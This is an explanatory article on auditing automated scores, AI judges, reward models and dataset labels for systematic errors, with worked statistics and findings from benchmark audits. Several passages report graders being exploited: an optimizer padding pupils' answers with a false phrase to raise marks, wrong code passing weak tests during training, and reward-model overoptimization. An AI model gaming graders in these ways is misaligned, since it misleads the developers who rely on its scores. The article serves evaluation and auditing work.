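# Auditing automated scores and training labels for systematic errors

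## How automated scores work, and how a pass rate can hide their errors

An automated score is a mark that a computer program gives to the output of an AI system. Developers of language models (programs that write text, code or worked solutions in reply to a request) use these scores to test finished models and to decide what a model in training should learn to do more often. Training produces too many responses for people to grade. Even the deliberately simple experiments on sums with decimal numbers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) produced 256 responses to grade at every training step. An audit re-examines some of a score's verdicts, by hand or with a more reliable grader, to find mistakes and see whether they follow a pattern.

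### Where the scores come from

An automated grader is any program or model that assigns a score without a person. The simplest is an answer checker, which compares a final answer with a stored reference answer. For example, if a model is asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads and ends its working with 1/2, the checker accepts the answer because it matches the stored reference.

Even checking a final answer against a reference takes several steps, each of which is a design decision. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026), built for competition mathematics, takes the last boxed expression in the response, strips units, currency signs and similar clutter from both answers, and compares them. If they still differ but both are numbers, it compares them numerically with a tolerance of one millionth. If that doesn't produce a match, an algebra program subtracts one expression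 from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero, with a limit of five seconds. When a response contains no boxed answer, the checker accepts an explicit "the final answer is", but it never uses the last number in the text, because a number in the working could match the reference by accident.

The usual grader for code is a test suite. For example, a program that should sort a list passes if it returns the right list for each of a few inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has only about three tests per exercise.

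An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade responses. For example, *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reproduces a prompt for judging whether two answers are mathematically equivalent, which gives 1/2 and 0.5 as an example of equivalent answers. A reward model is also a language model, but developers train it on human preferences, typically records of which of two replies a person liked better, and it outputs a number. It might give 2.1 to a courteous reply to a complaint and −0.4 to a curt one. These numbers have no natural unit and are meaningful only relative to each other.

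Many of these graders rely on a label, which is the stored answer, class or preference that training or testing treats as correct. "Spam", attached to an email in a data set, is a label, and so is the 1/2 in the checker's file. Labels can be wrong too, and a checker that compares answers perfectly against a wrong label will still mark correct answers wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, have errors.

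### From a score to training data

A score or label can enter training by three routes. The most direct is imitation, in which developers show the model a task with its label and adjust the model until it reproduces the label. A score can also act as a filter. Developers collect many responses, keep those the grader accepts, and train a model to imitate them. Finally, a score can serve as a reward. The model being trained (the policy) writes its own responses, and their scores determine which become more likely. Developers often use several of these routes to train one model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of language models, describes imitation of filtered examples, then tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, then rewards from automated graders.

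*PaperSearchQA* (2026) describes the reward route as a loop in which the policy generates a response, a grader verifies it, and training reinforces or discourages everything in that response, the intermediate reasoning included. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works by comparison within a group. The policy writes several responses to one task, and each response i receives an advantage

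A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If one response out of four passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the accepted response gets +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The arithmetic is the same if the accepted response is wrong and one of the rejected ones was right.

The same grading mistake has different effects depending on whether the score is used as a filter or as a reward. When a correct response is marked wrong, a filter drops one example from the training set, while a reward pushes the policy away from that response. The lasting damage depends heavily on which grading mistakes the policy can learn to provoke.

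### Random and systematic errors

A pass/fail grader can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong response, which is a false pass (a false positive in statistics), or reject a right one, which is a false fail (a false negative).

The other distinction is whether errors follow a pattern, which Egashira and colleagues define formally. Let V(x, y) be the grader's verdict on response y to task x, and V*(x, y) the verdict of a hypothetical perfect grader. An error is random if, for a given value of V*, it does not depend on x or y, as though someone flipped a fixed share of the verdicts at random. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the task or the response, such as format, length or the presence of a certain word.

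Two checkers with the same false-fail rate can make different kinds of errors. Suppose one checker compares answers character by character, so it rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". If a tenth of all right answers are written as decimals like this, its false-fail rate is 10%. A second checker handles decimals correctly but has an unreliable connection and loses a tenth of all right answers at random, so its false-fail rate is also 10%. If a wrongly rejected answer is graded again, the unreliable checker will probably accept it, but the character-matching checker will reject it every time. The two checkers also give different results for two equally able models, one of which always writes fractions and the other always decimals. The unreliable checker accepts 90% of each model's right answers, while the character-matching checker accepts all of them from the model that writes fractions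 and none from the model that writes decimals.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection of a rewrite is a false fail. The most tolerant of the four checkers audited accepted 95.2% of the rewrites it is supposed to handle, but it rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals.

Xin also found a systematic false pass in a different checker, which accepted any number within one part in ten thousand of the stored answer. Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, because an error of one was then within the tolerance. The checker's average false-pass rate on this test was 16.0%, which does not describe its behavior in either range.

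### What the pass rate adds up to

A pass rate is the share of attempts that a grader accepts. Let p be the true success rate, f the false-fail rate (the share of right responses that the grader rejects) and g the false-pass rate (the share of wrong responses that it accepts). Accepted responses are either right ones that survived grading or wrong ones that slipped through, so

observed pass rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

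Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same identity for AI judges, though nothing in it is special to them. Put in p = 60%, f = 10% and g = 15%, and count over 1,000 responses:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right responses | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong responses | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The observed pass rate is 60%, the same as the true rate, even though 120 of the 1,000 grades (12%) are wrong. Sixty of the 600 accepted responses were graded incorrectly, so a training set built from them would be 10% faulty, and you couldn't tell this from the pass rate.

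The match is a coincidence. Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel only when the true success rate is g/(f + g), which here is 0.15/0.25 = 60%. Below that rate the measured pass rate is too high, and above it the measured pass rate is too low. With the same f and g, a model that truly succeeds 30% of the time scores 37.5% and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82.5%, so a real difference of 60 points appears as 45.

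The share of wrong responses in a filtered training set varies much more. When the true success rate is 90%, under 2% of the accepted responses are wrong. When it is 30%, 28% are wrong. The grader is the same in both cases, but in the second there are more wrong responses for it to accept. Developers who filter responses to hard tasks should therefore expect more errors in the resulting set than they would guess from the grader's error rates.

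Given f and g, one can run the identity backwards:

p = (observed pass rate − g) / (1 − f − g).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges, with f and g estimated from a sample that people have also graded. It corrects the total but doesn't show which 120 grades were wrong, so it doesn't help someone who has already trained on the passes.

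The correction also assumes that the error rates f and g stay the same from one use to the next, and they often don't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the denominator, 1 − f − g, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. For one AI judge, Mistral Large, it was 0.52 on mathematics answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, with an uncertainty range for the latter that includes zero. Fiedler then compared the two models after correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates, and in one case the better model ranked lower with high confidence.

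### When the errors sit in one small group

Because f and g are averages, the identity holds whatever pattern the errors follow, so it can't be used to detect one. Suppose a model responds once to each of 1,000 tasks and truly succeeds on 60% of every type of task. The grader scores 970 of the responses correctly. The other 30 tasks have stored answers written as fractions, and the grader rejects every response to them because the model writes decimals. It therefore fails 18 correct responses, and the overall pass rate is 58.2% instead of 60%. Chance alone can move a pass rate on 1,000 tasks by up to about three points either way, so this drop would not stand out. But on those 30 tasks the observed pass rate is zero instead of 60%, and a training set filtered by this grader will contain no examples from them.

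Suppose instead that the grader accepts every response on those 30 tasks. The overall pass rate rises to 61.2%. About 2% of all accepted responses are now wrong, which many developers would tolerate, but 40% of the accepted responses from the 30 tasks are wrong. Errors confined to one group of tasks can't shift the overall rate by more than the group's share of the tasks, which is three points here, even if every response in the group is graded wrongly. The errors do show up in the per-task results, as tasks that the model never passes or always passes.

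Real errors cluster similarly. Zhang trained a small model on 250 MBPP exercises, using the original tests as the reward, and counted a program as a false pass if it passed those tests but failed a far larger extra set. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model to find exercises whose tests accepted wrong programs. During training, false passes made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 exercises that this check flagged, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. These errors persist because a wrong program that passes three weak tests once will pass them every time.

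The extra tests have faults of their own, so the raw count implies roughly twice as much bad code as there is. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 apparent false passes under written rules and found that 47.57% were wrong code. Much of the rest came from defects in the extra tests, disputed conventions or time limits. The concentration of false passes in a minority of exercises is still well established.

People find these errors by reading individual cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In one example, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of such tasks, led testers to underestimate the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

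### Why agreement with human graders is not enough

The usual evidence that a grader is sound is a high rate of agreement with people. But agreement is also an average, so it can hide errors in the same way a pass rate can. In the example with 60 false passes and 60 false fails, the grader agrees with a perfect human on 88% of responses. In the example with the 30 mishandled tasks, it agrees on 98.2%, even though it marks every correct answer to those tasks as wrong.

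*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives a small example of how an accuracy figure can hide where the errors occurred. It tested an AI grader on constructed answers whose correctness was known in advance. The grader was right 99.1% of the time on answers built from the MATH-500 problem set. Across that set and a second set, it made three errors in 273 cases, all among the 60 cases in which the answer was empty. Three errors are too few to estimate an error rate, but a reader who saw only the 99.1% would not know that empty answers might be a problem.

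Another limit of agreement is that it describes only the responses in the comparison sample. In *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning*, Condor and Pardos trained a grader to imitate 781 human ratings of pupils' answers to a question about the pitch of a tapped glass. The grader reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) on answers held back from training. They then trained a second program to raise the grader's marks by adding stock phrases to pupils' answers or deleting passages from them. In one experiment they supplied only phrases that should earn nothing, but the program still reached the target mark. In its most successful runs, 84.3% of its edits added the same false statement, "sound is more dense", often several times to one answer.

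## Why errors collect at the extremes, and how to choose what to read

Reading individual cases is slow, so an auditor can check only a small part of what an automated grader has scored. Auditors often start with the highest and lowest scores. There is a statistical reason to expect errors there, and it also explains when the extremes are the wrong place to look.

### The selection effect

Suppose every response has a true quality q and the grader adds an error e, so that the score is s = q + e. Measure each from its average, so that 0 is an average score. Let q and e be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with variances σq² and σe². Over all responses the error averages zero. Among responses with a particular score s, the expected error is

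E[e | s] = s · σe² / (σq² + σe²).

To derive this, we split the error into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, e = b·s + r, and choose b so that r is uncorrelated with s. That requires b = Cov(e, s) / Var(s). Because q and e are independent, the covariance of e with q + e is σe², and the variance of s is σq² + σe². Under these normal distributions, r is also independent of s, so it still averages zero once we know the score, and the expected error is b·s.

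If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and error a standard deviation of 0.5, then b = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. A response that scores 3 has an expected error of 0.6, and the grader has overrated about 91% of such responses. At a score of −3, the expected error is −0.6. The expected error is 20% of the score at every level, so the top responses are still better than the rest, but by less than the difference in their scores.

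Because the errors in this model have no pattern, an auditor who reads the top responses will find inflated scores but no common cause to fix. When the grader is an AI judge whose verdicts vary from run to run, regrading can confirm the lack of a pattern. If that variation is the only problem, responses that scored 3 will average 2.4 when regraded.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the other half of the formula, the expected true quality at a given score. If independent normal noise were the only source of error, this expected quality would always rise with the score. The paper's experiments optimized responses against one reward model and used a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The gold score rose at first and then fell, so real reward models must make other kinds of errors too. The paper suggests that these errors occur mainly on responses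 unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Selection also weakens the link between score and quality among the top responses. In the normal model, a score that correlates 0.9 with quality over all responses correlates only about 0.54 with it inside the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation falls toward zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors, which are occasionally enormous, the correlation can turn negative, so that a higher score among the top responses tends to go with lower quality. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the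 top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The concentration of errors among top scores is a risk for anyone who trains on the top responses, but it helps an auditor find errors. How much it helps depends on the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the true quality of responses scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (very large ones are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer), expected quality keeps rising. If errors are heavy-tailed enough compared with quality, expected quality falls back to the average, and the highest scores are high only because of error. The paper also reports scores sampled from two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. These scores looked mostly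 light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for random strings of text. For reward models like these, an auditor should expect a mixture of good and overrated responses at the top.

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption for normally distributed error and quality. When the two have a covariance c, the fraction in the formula becomes (σe² + c) / (σq² + σe² + 2c). With the same standard deviations as before and c = 0.2, the expected error at a score of 3 rises from 0.6 to 0.82. With c = −0.2, it drops to 0.18, because the grader tends to overscore weak responses the most and little of that error appears among the top scores.

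### When the error comes from a specific flaw

Auditors usually look for systematic errors, such as a phrase or format that earns points it shouldn't, rather than random noise. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% of responses have a flaw that adds 3 to their score. An ordinary response then has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3, and a flawed one has a 50% chance. Out of 10,000 responses, about 13 ordinary and 50 flawed ones score above 3, so about 79% of the responses above 3 are flawed.

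An auditor who reads 50 of them will see the flaw in about 39 and could hardly miss it. If the auditor instead reads 50 responses at random, there is a 60% chance (0.99 to the power 50) of seeing no flawed ones, and even one or two would probably look like isolated oddities.

If the flaw adds only 0.5, a flawed response exceeds 3 with probability 0.62%, and about 4% of the responses scoring above 3 are flawed. That is still more than four times the rate in the whole set, but it means only two cases in 50, mixed in with 48 that scored high for other reasons. It would also take about 36,000 responses to get 50 scores that high.

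| Flaw | Flawed share above a score of 3 | Expected in 50 read from there | Expected in 50 read at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on 1% of responses | 79% | 39 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 on 1% of responses | 4% | 2 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 on 20% of responses | 53% | 27 | 10 |
| +3 on 1% of responses, all of which would otherwise score around −3 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The third row is closer to a mild preference for long answers. The property appears in 27 of the top 50 responses, but also in a fifth of all responses. An auditor who reads only the top 50 can't tell whether 27 is unusual, so they also need a random sample as a baseline.

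In the last row the flaw is as large as in the first, but it lifts bad responses to an average score instead of lifting average ones to the top. The flawed responses make up 1% of every part of the score range, so reading the extremes finds no more of them than reading at random. This might happen if a grader gave partial credit to any response with the right headings, however poor the content.

### Tasks that a model always fails

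A pass/fail grader gives only two scores, so you can't pick out examples with extreme scores to read. But if a model attempts every task many times, each task has a pass rate, and the tasks at 0% and 100% can serve as the extremes.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that, for the most capable models, a 0% pass rate over many trials (such as 100) most often signals a broken task rather than an incapable agent. Whether this holds depends on what else is in the test.

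Suppose 5% of tasks are broken so that nothing passes, and the model solves each of the others half the time. A sound task fails ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024. The probability that a task with ten failures is broken is therefore

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,024) = 98%.

Now suppose that another 10% of tasks are sound but truly beyond the model. The probability falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.85/1,024) = 33%.

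More attempts can separate broken tasks from very hard ones, but they won't improve the second figure, because a task that the model can't do and a task that nobody can pass both fail every time. If the model solved that extra 10% of tasks once in 20 attempts, a task that failed ten times in a row would have a 45% chance of being broken, and one that failed 100 times in a row would have a 99% chance. So the advice is sound when broken tasks outnumber tasks that the model can't do. That becomes more likely as models improve, and is less likely on a test designed to be too hard for current models.

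The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent when they fail because of the same limitation in the environment, such as too little memory. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a temporary fault ruins all ten attempts at a task. Even if no task is beyond the model's ability, the 98% then drops to 72%. The ruined scores are still grading errors, but rereading the task wouldn't reveal their cause.

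*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can complete long chains of dependent calls to software services. It groups its tasks by simulated setting and chain length, and in some groups, every model failed every attempt. The paper says these failures could reflect either real difficulty or an instruction that omits a requirement the grader checks, and it leaves the question open. The pooled pass rate is 77.0% with those groups and 83.7% without them, but removing them doesn't change the ranking because all models fail them. Some other groups with only one to three passes have pass rates far below what the models' success on the separate steps would imply, which points toward an incomplete instruction.

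Someone usually has to read the failed attempts to settle it. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing such tasks, suggests running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. It also recommends checking whether attempts fail at the part the task's author said would be difficult. If that part is an algorithm and every attempt fails on a file name, the task is hard for the wrong reason.

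Anthropic's guide recommends storing a reference solution that passes all the graders, which proves that a task is solvable. This check can still miss broken tasks. The guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, which found that a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A reference solution written by someone who knew that location would pass.

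### Faults that leave a middling pass rate

Many faults reject only some correct answers, so pass rates on the affected tasks never fall to 0%. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own tests that asked agents to reach a stated score, while the grader required them to exceed it. Anthropic notes that this penalized models that followed the instruction, and that models that ignored it did better. The pass rate on such a task therefore depends on which models took it.

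Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar fault in a test of agents that answer questions from a folder of financial documents. The stored answer to one question contained a component that the question hadn't asked for. Six models from different companies each attempted the question six times, and the grader accepted 12 of the 36 attempts. That 33% pass rate wouldn't attract attention, since a fairly hard question could produce it. But all 12 passes came from the three models that happened to include the extra component, and the other three models scored zero. A table of pass rates by task and model would have shown those zeros.

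Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use patterns across models more generally. They make the common assumption that a model's average score sums up its ability. If that is true, various statistics for each question should fall within predictable ranges, and a question outside them is worth checking. For example, strong models should pass a question more often than weak ones, so a question that mostly weak models pass may have a wrong stored answer, whatever its overall pass rate. When experts reviewed the questions the method flagged across nine benchmarks, up to 84% were faulty. The method can't flag a fault that affects all models in proportion to their ability.

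Tasks that a model always passes are a less efficient place to search. Suppose 5% of tasks have tests that accept anything, 40% are easy enough that the model never fails, and the model solves each of the rest half the time. Then only about 11% of the tasks the model passes in all ten attempts have faulty tests.

Finding a grading fault also doesn't tell you how much of a low score it explains. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed several problems, including a grader that rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…", and ran the model with less restrictive software. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the test's official results page, attributes much of the improvement to the new software, along with manual scoring that fixed a few grading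 errors. The new software alone raised the score to 78%, which accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained.

### What each way of sampling can find

Only a random sample lets an auditor draw conclusions about the overall error rate without further adjustment, and this works even when the auditor finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So finding no errors in 100 cases rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 cases with no errors.

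Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. Sánchez read 25 answers that the grader had passed, from a pool of 748, and found no mistakes. According to the paper, this result is still consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 13%, close to the 12% given by the approximation 3/n, where n is the sample size. At 13%, more than 90 answers in the pool would be wrong.

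Reading the extremes, by contrast, can quickly turn up many examples of one fault, as it did with the +3 flaw, but the share of errors there can't be used to estimate the share among the other cases. The method also works with other rankings, such as labels ranked by a model's confidence in them or coding tasks ranked by how often models fail them.

An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor reads in each case. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a coding test, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, which led to 161 flagged tasks. In a separate check, an AI judge read the records of attempts and flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had not flagged.

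A third option is to read the cases on which two graders disagree. When two pass/fail graders disagree, one of them must be wrong. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases, and each grader is wrong in half of those. An auditor therefore finds each grader's errors five times as often as in a random sample. Under the same assumptions, this method misses the 1% of cases on which both graders are wrong.

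Sánchez's audit, which compared the original grader with a second automated grader, supports this. Where the two agreed, a human check of 39 verdicts found no errors. Where the second grader accepted an answer that the original had rejected, the human reviewer agreed with the second grader in 30 of 34 cases. The reviewer was Sánchez, the paper's only author, though he didn't see which model had written an answer or how the machine had graded it. *Differences That Matter* (2025) reports a comparable yield for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It generated 1,000 questions on which the model disagreed with a group of other models, and the model was wrong on 81.3% of them.

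Looking for disagreement between graders won't reveal errors that have a shared cause. Two answer checkers that use the same wrong stored answer will reject the same correct responses. For the question with the unrequested component, a second grader that followed the stored answer would have made the same error.

None of these designs shows why a response scored as it did. If the top responses are long, the grader may be rewarding length, or it may be rewarding informative answers that happen to be long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how a reward model might learn to use length as a substitute for quality. Matched pairs can separate these explanations. The auditor takes a response, changes one property that shouldn't matter, for example by padding it with empty sentences, and has both versions graded. Xin ran this kind of test by converting stored answers between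 fractions and decimals.

Matched pairs also help find small flaws that are hard to see at the extremes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 by comparing unrelated responses, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, an auditor needs about 64 responses with the property and 64 without it. Matched pairs cancel out differences in response quality, so if the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, about ten pairs are enough. However, the auditor has to suspect the property in advance, and the edit must not change the true quality. Padding, for example, may make an answer worse, in which case an unchanged score is itself an error.

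### Estimating an error rate from an uneven sample

Auditors usually want both many examples of errors and a fair estimate of how common errors are. A stratified sample can supply both. The auditor divides the items into bands, samples each band separately, and weights each band by its size. Suppose there are 10,000 scored items and time to read 200:

| Band | Items | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors in the band |
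|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 100 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Bottom scores | 400 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Middle | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 51 | 255 |

The weighted estimate is 255 errors in 10,000, or 2.55%. Pooling the sample gives 51 errors in 200, or 25.5%, which is ten times too high because half of the items read came from bands that hold 5% of all items. The table also shows that the middle has the lowest error rate but more errors in total than either extreme. Repairing every error at the top and bottom would leave about 95.

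The estimate is less certain than it looks because the single error found in the middle band counts as 95 errors. If the auditor had found none there, the estimate would be 1.6%, and with two it would be 3.5%. A random sample of 200 would have estimated the error rate about as precisely, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points against 1.0 for the stratified sample, but the auditor would have found about five errors to learn from instead of 51.

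The auditor would have estimated the rate most precisely, for the same amount of reading, by sampling each band in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. That would have meant reading about 165 items from the middle, 28 from the bottom and 7 from the top. But seven items might not be enough to recognize what the errors at the top have in common, so an auditor has to decide how much precision to give up to see the pattern more clearly.

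It also helps to fix the sampling plan before looking at any cases, because an auditor who keeps reading wherever errors turn up no longer knows how to weight the cases. Sánchez recorded a plan in advance and drew a stratified sample of 84 answers. The paper still left its original scores unchanged and reported the audit beside them, but the audit weakened some conclusions. Under the original grader, four of the six models were clearly less accurate when the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. After Sánchez removed two questions that the review had found defective, only two models still showed a clear drop.

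### Correcting machine grades with a small human sample

A human-checked sample can also correct the average of a much larger set of machine grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, which for a pass rate is short. Let f be the machine's grade (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and Y the human's. The machine grades N items that nobody has checked, and a person also grades n further items. The estimate is

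(average of f over the N unchecked items) − (average of f − Y over the n checked items).

The second term, which the paper calls the rectifier, measures how much higher the machine's scores are than the person's. Suppose the machine passes 70% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 400 more, a person finds 32 false passes and 8 false fails, so the machine's pass rate on that sample is 24/400, or 6 points, too high. Subtracting those 6 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 64%.

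The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N),

which comes to 3.2 points here. The 400 human grades alone would give an interval of about 4.7 points either way, and it would take nearly 900 human grades to match the combined estimate. The method gains this precision because the machine is right most of the time, so f − Y varies less than Y does.

If the machine's grades are poor, using them can widen the interval instead of narrowing it. If the verdicts in this example were unrelated to correctness, the interval would widen to about 6.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the machine. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine's grades a weight λ chosen from the data. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human grades, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the weighted version to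 AI evaluation and notes that for any fixed λ the estimate remains unbiased even when the machine grader is biased.

In the basic method, that guarantee assumes that the checked items come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones, and a sample of extremes doesn't. If the 40 errors in the top band of the earlier example were all false passes, a rectifier computed from that band would lower the pass rate of all 10,000 items by 80 percentage points. An auditor who has sampled by band should compute a rectifier for each band and weight it by the band's size.

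The method takes the human grades as correct. Like Rogan and Gladen's correction, it changes only the average and doesn't show which grades are wrong.

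## Wrong labels found by ranking them

Stored labels don't come with a score, so an auditor who wants to check the most suspicious ones first has to score them. One way is to train a model on the labels and rank the items by how strongly the model's predictions disagree with their labels. This works when most of the labels are right. A model trained on thousands of correctly labeled photographs will usually recognize a dog labeled "fox".

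### How confident learning works

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) turned this idea into a procedure for data sets in which every item belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. The procedure needs only the labels and a model's predicted probability of every class for each item.

The probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each item's probabilities come from a model that didn't train on that item. A model can memorize a wrong label during training and then predict it confidently. To avoid this, the auditor splits the data into, for example, four parts, trains a model on three, uses it to predict the fourth, and repeats until every item has a prediction.

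The method then sets a threshold for each class j:

t_j = average of p(j) over the items labeled j,

where p(j) is the predicted probability of class j. An item counts as likely to belong to class j if its p(j) is at least t_j. If an item reaches the threshold for several classes, the method picks the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, the method leaves the item out of the count. The thresholds differ because models are more confident about some classes than others. If a model gives about 95% to most photographs labeled "dog", then 80% for "dog" on a photograph labeled "fox" is weak evidence of a mistake.

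Suppose six emails have these labels and predictions:

| Email | Given label | p(spam) | p(not spam) | Likely class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | spam | +0.80 |
| 2 | spam | 0.80 | 0.20 | spam | +0.60 |
| 3 | spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | not spam | −0.80 |
| 4 | not spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | not spam | +0.80 |
| 5 | not spam | 0.25 | 0.75 | not spam | +0.50 |
| 6 | not spam | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither | −0.10 |

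The threshold for spam is the average of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, which is 0.60. The threshold for "not spam" is the average of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.45, which is 0.70. Email 3 has the label "spam", but its 0.90 for "not spam" is well above 0.70, so the method counts it as a likely error. Email 6 reaches neither threshold. Counting the other five by given and likely class gives this table:

| | Likely spam | Likely not spam |
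|---|---|---|
| Labeled spam | 2 | 1 |
| Labeled not spam | 0 | 2 |

The second row adds up to two, but three emails have that label, so the method scales the row up to 0 and 3. The table then accounts for all six emails. The given and likely classes differ for one of them, so the estimated error rate is one in six.

That estimate determines how many items people check, starting with those that have the lowest margin. An item's margin is the model's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other class. Email 3 has the lowest margin, so a person checks it. A simpler rule, which flags every item whose label isn't the class the model rates most probable, would also have flagged email 6, even though the model gives its label almost the same probability as the top class.

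Estimating the error rate requires assuming that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the item's true class. Under this assumption, labelers can mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but they are no more likely to mislabel a blurry leopard than a sharp one. Real labelers presumably do worse on blurry pictures, so the estimate is approximate.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on errors they had planted themselves, which satisfied this assumption by design. They changed a fifth of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 67% and 70% of the items the method flagged had a changed label, and it flagged 86% to 88% of all the changed labels. When they changed 40% of the labels, a model trained on all the items scored around 60% on an unaltered test set, and a model trained without the flagged items scored around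 87%.

The yield was lower on real data. In a random sample of 500 flagged training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 58% had a problem of some kind. Many of these problems came from the list of classes rather than the labeler's choice. ImageNet has separate classes for "tub" and "bathtub", and lists "maillot" (a swimsuit) twice. Such overlaps are easy to see in the table of given against likely classes, because hundreds of items fall in one cell.

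### Label errors in ten standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used test sets and sent the items it flagged to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers judged each item. They saw the given label and the model's suggestion in random order and could choose either, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five thought the given label applied.

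| Test set | Content | Flagged | Confirmed, of those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
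| 20news | online discussion posts | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | 1.35% |

The workers checked every flagged item, except in QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, where they checked random samples of 2,500 and 1,000 flagged items. On average across the datasets, they confirmed 51% of the flags, and the label error rate was 3.3%. The 3.3% is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items.

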